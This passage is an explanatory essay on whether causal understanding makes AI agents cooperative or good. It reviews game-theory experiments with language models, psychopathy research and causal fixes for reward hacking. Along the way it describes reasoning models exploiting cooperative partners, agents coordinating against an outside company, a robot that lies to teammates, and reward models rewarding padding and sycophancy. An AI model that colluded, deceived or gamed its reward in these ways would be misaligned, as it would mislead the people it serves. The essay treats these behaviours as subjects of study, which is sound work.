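$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.8$, cooperating earns 15 points on average and defecting earns 9. With $\delta = 0.25$, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3.

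An agent that can't foresee its partner's reaction may defect in the long game and end up worse off. Causal knowledge therefore favours cooperation here, but only because of how this partner would react. An agent that knows its partner will cooperate regardless can take 5 points in every round by defecting, and an agent whose partner always defects only loses points by cooperating.

### When thinking about alternatives helps

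In *Counterfactual thinking in cooperation dynamics*, Pereira and Santos (2019) asked whether self-interested agents would cooperate more if they considered what would have happened had they acted otherwise. They modelled a population of 50 agents who play a public goods game in random groups of six. Each contributor puts in 1 point. If at least three members contribute, all six equally share 5.5 times the total contributed. Otherwise, the contributors lose their points and nobody gets anything.

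Some agents learn by imitation, which means they compare their earnings with another agent's and tend to copy that agent if it has earned more. Counterfactual thinkers compare what they earned with what they would have earned if they had made the other choice and everyone else's choices had stayed the same.

If two members of a group contribute, they lose 1 point each and the others break even, so an imitator concludes only that contributing is a bad idea. A counterfactual thinker who kept its point works out that a third contribution would have brought every member 3 × 5.5/6 = 2.75 points, giving it a net gain of 1.75 points after subtracting its own contribution. In the model, agents compare average earnings over many possible groups, so the contrast is less stark than in this single group.

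A population of imitators spent most of its time with few contributors, while a population of counterfactual thinkers spent most of its time in a stable mixture of contributors and free-riders. Cooperation was high even when agents used counterfactual thinking only rarely and imitated the rest of the time.

Pereira and Santos then removed the threshold, so that any number of contributions produced a benefit. Counterfactual thinking now made almost no difference, and defection took over whichever way the agents learned. Each point given returned only about 0.92 points to the giver, and a counterfactual thinker could work that out. In this model, thinking about alternatives helps an egoist cooperate when its own contribution may be decisive. Pereira and Santos also assume that agents can find out, with some error, what the other choice would have earned them, which they call a strong assumption.

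Machine-learning researchers tried a related idea before large language models became common. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks in two computer games where agents collect apples. In Cleanup, somebody has to spend time cleaning a river or the apples stop growing. In Harvest, the apples run out if everyone picks too many. Agents earned points for their own apples, and some also earned a reward for causal influence, which measures how much an agent's action changes what the others do. For agent $k$ it is

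$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\, p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j) \;\Big\|\; \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\, p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j) \right]$$

Here $a_k$ is the action agent $k$ took, $\tilde a_k$ ranges over all the actions it could have taken, $a_j$ is another agent's action and $s_j$ is what that other agent sees. The first term gives the probabilities of the other agent's actions given $k$'s actual action. The second gives the same probabilities averaged over all of $k$'s possible actions. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of its apples and its influence.

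For example, suppose a teammate goes left 90% of the time if agent $k$ moves and 10% of the time if $k$ stays put, and $k$ is equally likely to do either. On average, the teammate goes left half the time. If $k$ moves, its influence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the teammate ignores $k$, the influence is 0.

Groups that included agents with this reward collected significantly more apples in both games than groups without it. In one run of Cleanup, the influential agent moved only when going after an apple, so its movements signalled to a teammate that there was an apple outside the teammate's field of view.

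One comparison separates the effect of predicting other agents' actions from the effect of being rewarded for influencing them. Jaques and colleagues had agents learn to predict one another's next actions, use the predictions to calculate their own influence, and receive a reward for it. Other agents learned to make the same predictions but got no reward for influence. The agents that only learned to predict collected more apples than ordinary agents with no such training, but fewer than the agents rewarded for influence.

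The formula also gives an agent credit for harmful influence, such as blocking another agent's path. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it doesn't arise when agents influence each other through messages, because a listener can ignore a message that isn't useful. In their games, the agents that messages influenced most also tended to earn higher rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They add that a liar would lose its influence only if it kept meeting the same listeners. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later rewarded agents for influencing the situations that other agents end up in, but its agents also shared a team reward, so their interests did not conflict.

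Language models can consider alternatives when prompted, without special training. In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), language-model agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and each decides how much to take. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that smaller models in GovSim consistently used up the resource despite good intentions. Piatti and colleagues found that agents made the resource last longer when a prompt led them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

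In the game with four players and 10 points each, a selfish player would ask only how its own choice affects its score. If the others give, it gets 20 points by giving and 25 by keeping its points. A player could also ask "What if everyone did this?", which is another causal question. Each player gets 20 points if everyone gives and 10 if everyone keeps. A player can answer both questions correctly using the same causal model. But no player can make the others' choices for them, so a player who acts on the answer to the second question is following a moral rule, and the causal model supplies only the facts needed to apply it.

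### Reasoning that reduces cooperation

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play the one-shot game with four players and doubled contributions, 100 times in each condition. The model contributed its points in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first worked through fifteen reasoning steps. Most of that drop had already occurred with five or six steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

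They then compared models from four companies with reasoning versions from the same companies. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 single-round games:

| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: without | Prisoner's dilemma: with | Public goods: without | Public goods: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
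| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. The fall was small in the Claude row, the only one that compares the same model with and without reasoning before a decision. In the other rows, the companies trained the reasoning versions differently from their counterparts, so the results reflect both the training and the reasoning. All these models now have successors.

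Keeping your points earns you the most in a single round, so these results don't show that the reasoning models misunderstood the game. Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of them, but GPT-4o gradually stopped cooperating. Groups with two of each model cooperated in more than half of their choices at the start and fewer than half by the end.

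The o1 players may not have known how much they could gain or lose, since Li and Shirado did not tell them in advance that the game would continue. The prompt described future interactions only as uncertain, which isn't enough information for players to calculate whether cooperating would leave them better off.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied a longer game in which players could also pay to reward or punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't, and decided how much to give to its group's pot. The pot grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Players in the group that allowed rewards and punishments had another 20 tokens to spend on them. For each token spent, a player could give another member one token or take away three.

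The prompts described the rules without suggesting any goal. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens, and how often players gave 5 or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Gave 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
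| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five models that gave the least were all reasoning models, and the four ordinary models all gave more. People in the experiment that inspired this one gave 18.3 tokens, about as much as Llama. But o3-mini gave more as it reasoned more, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning itself made models selfish.

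The o3-mini players gave more at high effort than at low effort but earned less. Their average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, below the 40 each would have had if nobody had given, rewarded or punished. They also punished more often relative to how often they rewarded. Each punishment removes a total of four tokens from the game, so punishment probably accounts for part of the loss.

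### When models remember too much

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players have to remember defections in order to punish them, so longer memories might be expected to support cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Curse* with seven openly available language models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other. Copies of the same model played together for up to 500 rounds. Liu and colleagues told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and instructed them to maximise their long-term rewards. Because many more rounds were likely, a single gain from defecting would be worth very little if it ended cooperation.

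Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds the models could see. With no record at all, the models mostly defected, and a record of two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply. Longer records then reduced it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, cooperation stayed at 95% or above. These are some of the results:

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
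|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma when they could see at least one past round. GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated consistently in that game, almost stopped contributing in the public goods game.

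In the trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the length of the prompt was not the problem. They think an occasional defection leads to retaliation, and that both then stay in the record for dozens of rounds, giving the models reasons to defect again. When models with short and long records played each other, the ones with long records defected more.

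An investigator would want a complete record to decide who was to blame, but a player deciding what to do next has to consider whether cooperating now would lead the partner to cooperate again. The models' written reasoning suggests that they considered this less often as the record grew. Words about trust and lasting cooperation became rarer, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common.

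To test whether looking ahead affects cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained one model, Mistral 7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. The rate also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, neither of which was in the training examples.

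Predicting how a partner will respond is close to what Pearl means by causal understanding, so this is some of the better evidence that such understanding helps. But 98% of the training examples ended with a decision to cooperate. Although the researchers chose the examples for their reasoning rather than the decision, the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Training it on equally forward-looking examples that end in defection, for games where defection is the better strategy, would help show whether it learned to predict its partner's response or only to cooperate.

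Writing out reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The 7% figure comes from the game in which the model did worst, so it overstates the usual effect.

### Changing what defection leads to

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, looked for ways to make selfish agents cooperate without changing their aims. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), Qwen3-30B and the much older GPT-4o in the same four kinds of game as Liu and colleagues used. They told every model to maximise its own points.

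In single-round games, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The models that almost always defected included Gemini without reasoning and Qwen, which is not a reasoning model, so models evidently don't need written reasoning to defect. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that companies now train even their ordinary models on text that reasoning models produced, so a model with reasoning switched off may still have learned habits from that text.

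They then added one of four arrangements to each game:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners each round but can see how a new partner behaved before. In one version, they can also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know in advance what it will do.
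- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract requiring anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that player 2 points. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 because of the transfer, and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

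A mediator can achieve much the same without payments. Suppose it cooperates on behalf of both players if both use it, and if only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. A defector then can't exploit a player who uses the mediator. A player who expects the other to use the mediator gets 2 points by using it too and only 1 by defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues had each model propose its own contracts and rules for the mediators, and the players voted on which to use. The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is what the players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users keep switching to whichever models earn more.

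| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' behaviour | 0.227 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own behaviour only | 0.321 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts worked best in the mixed population, followed by mediation. One good proposal was often enough, since the other players could vote for it. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use the mediator the players had chosen, which explains much of mediation's lower score. Once users had moved away from the less successful models, contracts, mediation and repetition each restored almost full cooperation. Without any of the three, the same shift between models removed what little cooperation there had been, because defectors earned more.

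The models kept the same aims throughout and mostly justified their decisions by self-interest, but the consequences of defecting changed. Understanding those consequences is therefore useful for cooperation when a contract or a mediator has made cooperation serve each player's interests. This requires someone to enforce the contract or a mediator that everyone can trust. Repeated play requires neither, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains stable under any of these arrangements, since a player who expects everyone else to defect gains nothing by cooperating.

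### Long reasoning and causal understanding

Several of these experiments compare models that reason at length with models that don't, but longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean better causal understanding. In Li and Shirado's single-round game, a selfish agent that understands the payoffs perfectly will defect. In Liu and colleagues' long games, the researchers told agents to maximise their rewards, but an agent that defects usually earns less than it could. Written reasoning was associated with less cooperation in both studies. It may have helped models find the profitable choice in the single-round game but led them to miss it in the long games.

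The instructions differ too. Tewolde and colleagues and Liu and colleagues gave the models a selfish goal, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left the goal open. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o generate its own list of reasoning steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a list may give less because the list contains a selfish aim, rather than because it understands the game better.

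Training also matters, sometimes more than reasoning. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model played 16 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 64 points if both always cooperate and 32 if both always defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64 with or without extended thinking. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 31 and 49, depending on the model and the prompt. For the Claude models, moving to the next version changed scores far more than turning on extended thinking.

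Georgousis and colleagues also changed the payoffs to those of a stag hunt, a game in which the best response to a cooperating partner is to cooperate. Many models moved towards cooperation, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 often still played cautiously and earned less than they could have. Their caution in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore come more from a general tendency to avoid relying on a partner than from a careful reading of the payoffs. When the researchers changed only the names of the actions, the stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent.

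Changing the payoffs or the length of the game is a better test of whether a model responds to consequences. A selfish agent that understands a repeated prisoner's dilemma and faces a partner who punishes permanently should cooperate when another round is likely and defect when it isn't. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, the threshold is again a one-half probability of another round, since (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. They tested probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%, and cooperation with a regular partner hardly changed. All three are above the threshold, so the result is equally consistent with a model that has worked out the consequences and with one that cooperates in any repeated game.

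In the games with changing partners, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, although the incentive to cooperate is stronger when another round is more likely. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may have had trouble with long histories, but they have no explanation for why the models cooperated more when another round was less likely.

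## Whether causal understanding leads to good values

A contract can make selfish agents cooperate without changing their aims or improving their understanding. The main objection to expecting good values from causal understanding generalises this point:

1. An accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any goal that concerns the variables in the model.
2. Two agents can therefore have the same causal model and opposite goals.
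3. What an agent does depends on its goal as well as on its causal model.
4. So an agent can understand causes perfectly and still behave badly.

### One model, any goal

Richens and Everitt proved the first premise in the same paper where they showed that highly adaptable agents must have learned a causal model. If a causal model includes every common cause of its variables, anyone who has it can calculate the best policy for any utility function of those variables, even after interventions have changed the environment. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret of the calculated policies grows in proportion to the error. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could explain how training on narrow goals produces general competence, since an agent that has learned a causal model for one purpose needs no more data to use it for another.

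The other purpose may be bad. Suppose one self-driving car aims to avoid collisions and another aims to cause them, and each can only honk or stay silent. In the invented fleet figures, honking doubles the rate of collisions with drunk pedestrians and prevents collisions with sober ones.

| Aim | What the car knows about the horn | Best rule | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Only its average effect | Always honk | 4% |
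| Avoid collisions | Its effect on drunk and sober people | Honk only at sober people | 2% |
| Cause collisions | Only its average effect | Never honk | 5.2% |
| Cause collisions | Its effect on drunk and sober people | Honk only at drunk people | 7.2% |

With the extra knowledge, the careful car prevents 2 more collisions in every 100 encounters and the malicious car causes 2 more. The two gains are always equal when there are only two options.

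The theorem covers only goals that depend on variables in the model, so a car whose model doesn't include cyclists can't use it to hurt them. This offers little protection, because a car trained to keep pedestrians safe has to learn what endangers them. The proofs also don't let an observer work out an agent's goal from its causal model, because the observer must already know the goal to extract the model.

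The theorem shows that one model can serve opposite goals, but it doesn't show that agents with those goals could exist. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that they could. Its orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is close to what causal understanding provides. His examples include a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever.

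Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also avoids relying on the word "rational", because some philosophers consider certain goals irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures on every day except future Tuesdays, and would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than a slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, for instance by carefully booking all his operations for Tuesdays.

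The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. It could be true even if nearly every training method that produces good causal models also produces decent values. The objection therefore shows that causal understanding doesn't guarantee good values, but leaves open whether it makes them more likely.

Bostrom describes one way causal understanding might lead to good values. An agent that can change its own goals may find that others refuse to deal with it because they expect it to break its promises. It then has a reason to make keeping its promises a final goal, but only if others can inspect its goals and their trust is useful to it. In that case, understanding how others respond would have improved the agent's values.

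### Norms that an agent has and ignores

Pearl's own account of evil, which he sees as putting greed or grievance above society's norms, fits the objection well. In the Quanta Magazine interview, he compared a person's motives to software modules. One module permits a hungry person to act on greed or grievance. Others, including one called compassion, contain instructions to follow society's rules.

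Pearl said people would know that a robot was capable of evil when it consistently ignored the components that maintain its norms, whether programmed in or expected to be learned. Teaching such a robot more about society's rules wouldn't help, because it already has them. The open models in the simulated office behaved a little like this when they judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives, although nobody showed that greed or grievance played a part.

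Some kinds of wrongdoing also require causal knowledge. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues describe harm, manipulation and deception as ways of influencing someone's well-being, actions or beliefs, usually on purpose. Ward and colleagues defined deception formally in 2023, and Richens and Everitt list that definition among those that rely on causal models. To influence a belief on purpose, an agent has to predict what a listener will believe after each thing it might say.

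For example, when a teammate complains that the selfish robot striker should have passed, the striker could admit that it wanted its owner's bonus or claim that it hadn't seen the teammate. It predicts that teammates would stop passing to it if it admitted the truth, and that the teammate would believe the excuse, so it makes the excuse. An honest striker needs the same kind of prediction to explain its mistakes in a way its teammates will understand. Pearl wanted robots to share people's intuitions about cause and effect so that they could communicate meaningfully, but those intuitions would also make them better at lying.

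The same definitions can help developers prevent deception, because developers must define deception to penalise it. Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can obtain the causal models it needs. Richens and Everitt answer that a sufficiently capable agent must already contain such a model, and that observers can extract it.

### People who know and don't care

Psychologists have studied whether people can know right from wrong but lack the motive to act on it. Much of their evidence comes from research on psychopathy, a set of traits that includes dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt.

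Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), compared 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man answered 21 dilemmas, such as whether he would push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. All three groups accepted harm at a distance, such as flipping a switch, more readily than harm by direct contact. The groups did not differ significantly in their answers or in their scores on a questionnaire about matters such as the importance of keeping a promise to a friend. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in both other groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but do not care about it.

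Fourteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. On four of the eleven dilemmas where harming one person would help others, the psychopathic offenders accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups, but individual answers varied so much that the differences weren't statistically significant.

The dilemmas also used the question "Would you" do it, which is about choice rather than right and wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people with high levels of these traits differ from others in what they choose but not in what they judge to be right. This supports the idea that people can know what is right without being motivated to do it, but it conflicts with the finding that psychopathic offenders make the same choices as other people.

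Larger samples show small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. An "unusual" decision often meant sacrificing one person to save several, which is right according to some ethical theories, so it is weak evidence of misunderstanding morality.

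Other researchers think these tests miss what psychopaths fail to understand. In earlier work that Cima and colleagues describe, adult psychopaths typically judged that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant was as forbidden as hitting a waiter there. Aharoni and colleagues later repeated this kind of test but told participants that exactly half of the acts were moral violations, and psychopathy as a whole no longer predicted worse results. *Psychopaths and blame* argues that the hint made the task easier. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the answers, and participants with stronger emotional deficits still did worse. An intelligent person may therefore learn which acts other people call immoral from how they use the word, without understanding why those acts are wrong.

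*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* similarly criticizes the standard dilemmas for testing abstract principles rather than whether people understand what it is to cause distress. In its samples from the general public, psychopathic traits affected judgments about frightening people but had little effect on judgments about injuring them. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports asking some American online workers whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

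The evidence therefore supports the claim that people can have most of the moral knowledge these tests measure and still do serious wrong. It does not establish that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care, because their moral knowledge may have important gaps. Psychopaths are also poor examples of perfect causal understanding combined with bad values. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) cites research in which they had trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves.

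### Whether learning about the world can teach ethics

Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, uses this research to argue that ethical sensitivity may be hard to separate from general intelligence. He defines ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to notice and respond appropriately to the ethically relevant features of a situation. He thinks children acquire it largely through the same process by which they learn about causes.

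Other people affect a baby more than anything else in its environment, so it has to learn to predict them. By nine months, babies can work out what someone is trying to do. In their second year, they try to help adults who have failed at a task, even strangers, without being promised a reward. Three- and four-year-olds question rules from people in authority if the rules seem harmful or unfair. To predict other people accurately, a child has to represent what they want and believe from their point of view, and fairness requires the same skill. Children who are better at modelling other minds also tend to get on better with their peers.

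Railton found signs of similar models in adults when he polled his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, you can save five workers by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander will see you waving and step in front of the trolley. Either way, a gesture saves five people and leads one to his death. Between 60% and 70% of students said you should not beckon, while 70% to 90% said you should wave. Most said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving.

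Railton infers that the students imagined what sort of person would act this way and what that person might do next. If he is right, moral intuition depends on causal models of people as well as of trolleys. He admits that his polls were not controlled experiments.

Railton also acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful. In trust games, strongly Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the "economically rational" strategy. Many reasoning models behaved similarly when they kept their points in a public goods game. Railton replies that exploiting a community is easier than building one. Self-driving cars that share their data will learn to drive safely sooner than cars that keep it for their own advantage.

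This is a good reason for developers to build cooperative machines, but a single car could still do best by using everyone else's data and hiding its own. Members of a group may also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested coordinated against an outside company, so cooperation among agents does not necessarily serve people.

Railton's learners also start with curiosity and a willingness to trust and cooperate until experience teaches them otherwise. He says that an artificial system could take other people's perspectives without having feelings, if it can model their inner states and gives their goals weight for their own sake. The system can use a causal model to work out what those goals are. The malicious car also has to model pedestrians' goals to predict where they will walk, but it gives those goals no weight. Railton therefore makes a better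 case that learning can turn good dispositions into ethical skill than that learning can supply those dispositions.

He suggests that even superintelligent machines should see that people are more valuable as partners than as servants. This causal judgment would give a selfish machine a reason to treat people well, but only while people had something to offer.

Some philosophers defend a more direct link between knowledge and motivation, holding that anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong has at least some motive not to do it. On this view, psychopaths who call an act wrong but feel no reluctance to do it are only repeating how others talk. The evidence that intelligent people can learn to talk this way gives the view some support.

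David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, moral beliefs wouldn't by themselves motivate an agent to act well. Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis, which says that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, could hold even if Hume was wrong. A moral judgment might provide a motive that a stronger desire overrides. A machine might also be brilliant at planning but lack the faculty needed for moral judgment, or be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

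Even if moral judgments always motivate those who make them, causal beliefs are not moral judgments. A self-driving car can predict that its horn will startle a drunk man into the road without judging that this would be bad. It needs something more to get from the prediction to a judgment about what matters.

A more secure reply to the objection is that an agent has to understand harm to avoid it. The work on counterfactual harm showed that average outcomes can hide the harm a treatment does. In the table of the two cars, the well-meaning car that knew only the horn's average effect had twice as many collisions as the one that understood drunk and sober pedestrians. An agent with good values but no causal understanding can therefore do a lot of damage. But although an agent needs causal understanding to behave well, it can have that understanding without wanting to behave well.

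### Learning the goal that people intended

The most promising reply is that causal reasoning might help the reward model, a program used to train language models, learn the right goal from people's ratings. Developers rarely write down a utility function for a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model learns the wrong goal, the language model will pursue it.

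Suppose people rate 200 answers and approve only the correct ones. The writers who check their facts also tend to write more, so 70 of the 100 long answers are correct, compared with 30 of the 100 short ones. A reward model that can't easily recognise a correct answer can still measure length. It gives each long answer a 70% chance of approval and each short one a 30% chance, which matches the actual approval rates for answers like these.

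The language model then learns to raise its score by padding its answers. Lengthening a short wrong answer raises its predicted approval from 30% to 70%, although people would still reject it. The reward model has learned how likely approval is when one *observes* a long answer, but the language model should be trained on how approval changes when it *makes* an answer longer. Padding doesn't change approval. Using the reward model's prediction this way mistakes a correlation for a cause, as a fleet manager would by banning horns because collisions follow honks.

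Researchers call this reward hacking. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) lists several other forms of it in language models, including giving persuasive but incorrect answers, agreeing excessively with the user (sycophancy) and exploiting the biases of another language model acting as judge.

The underlying problem is older than chatbots. In the late 2010s, researchers who trained programs to imitate human drivers called one version of it causal confusion. A program that can see the brake light on the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light comes on because the driver has braked. Around 2022, researchers named a related failure goal misgeneralisation. They trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over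 obstacles, but it had learned a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

More data of the same kind wouldn't have corrected either mistake, because the two explanations made the same predictions throughout training. What helps is a case that separates them, such as a level with the coin somewhere else. For the reward model, the equivalent is a counterfactual pair, which consists of two answers that differ in only one respect:

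- A short wrong answer and a padded version of it differ only in length. People reject both, so length should not affect the score.
- A long wrong answer and a corrected version of the same length differ only in correctness. People approve only the corrected one, so correctness should affect the score.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that such pairs are hard to produce, since cutting a response from length 100 to length 50 will usually change more than its length, and the result is then not a true counterfactual. Its method doesn't need the pairs. Under the paper's causal diagram, if padding an answer never changes its score, scores should be statistically independent of length across the whole data set, so the training penalises any dependence between the two.

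According to the paper, independence is necessary but not sufficient. A reward model might give higher scores for padding in answers about cooking and equally lower scores for padding in answers about mathematics. If the two subjects are equally common, long and short answers could get the same range of scores overall, but a language model could still raise its score by padding its answers about cooking.

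Independence is also the right test only if the diagram is correct. In the example with 200 answers, a perfect judge of correctness would approve long answers more often because more of them are correct, so a rule requiring scores to be independent of length would penalise it.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* simulates a situation of this second kind. In its simulation, a hidden factor, the user's engagement, makes answers both better and longer, while people's preferences depend only on quality:

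$$Y = 2C + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the preference, $C$ is the quality of the content and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. A standard reward model learns a false weight $\hat w_L$ on length, so adding $\Delta L$ units of length without improving the content raises the reward by $\hat w_L \times \Delta L$. The causal version first strips the measures of quality and preference of anything length can predict, and gives length a weight of about zero.

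That answer is correct only because the simulation's designer decided that length had no effect. The simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Real people may care somewhat about length, and nobody knows how much.

A test on mathematical reasoning gives better evidence. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a reward model's internal representation of an answer into a part that should determine the score and a part that should not. The researchers took answers that people had preferred, grouped them by length, and found that the average score was nearly constant across groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Their reward model was also less sensitive to sycophancy than strong alternatives. However, the mathematics answers resembled those used in training, so this result doesn't show how the reward model would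 score the unusual answers that a language model might produce when optimized for a high score.

*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* rewards the language model itself during training for causally coherent reasoning as well as for accurate answers, so that shortcuts earn less reward. Developers still have to decide what the model should be accurate about.

Causal methods are therefore useful when an accidental feature accompanies quality, but flattery is a harder case than length. Padding doesn't make people approve of a wrong answer, at least in the examples above, but flattery sometimes does. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, agreement is a cause of approval, and a perfect causal model of the ratings would include it. To exclude it, somebody has to decide that an answer's truth matters more than people's approval. Researchers who treat sycophancy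 as a spurious feature have made that decision, and most people would agree with it, but they didn't learn it from the ratings.

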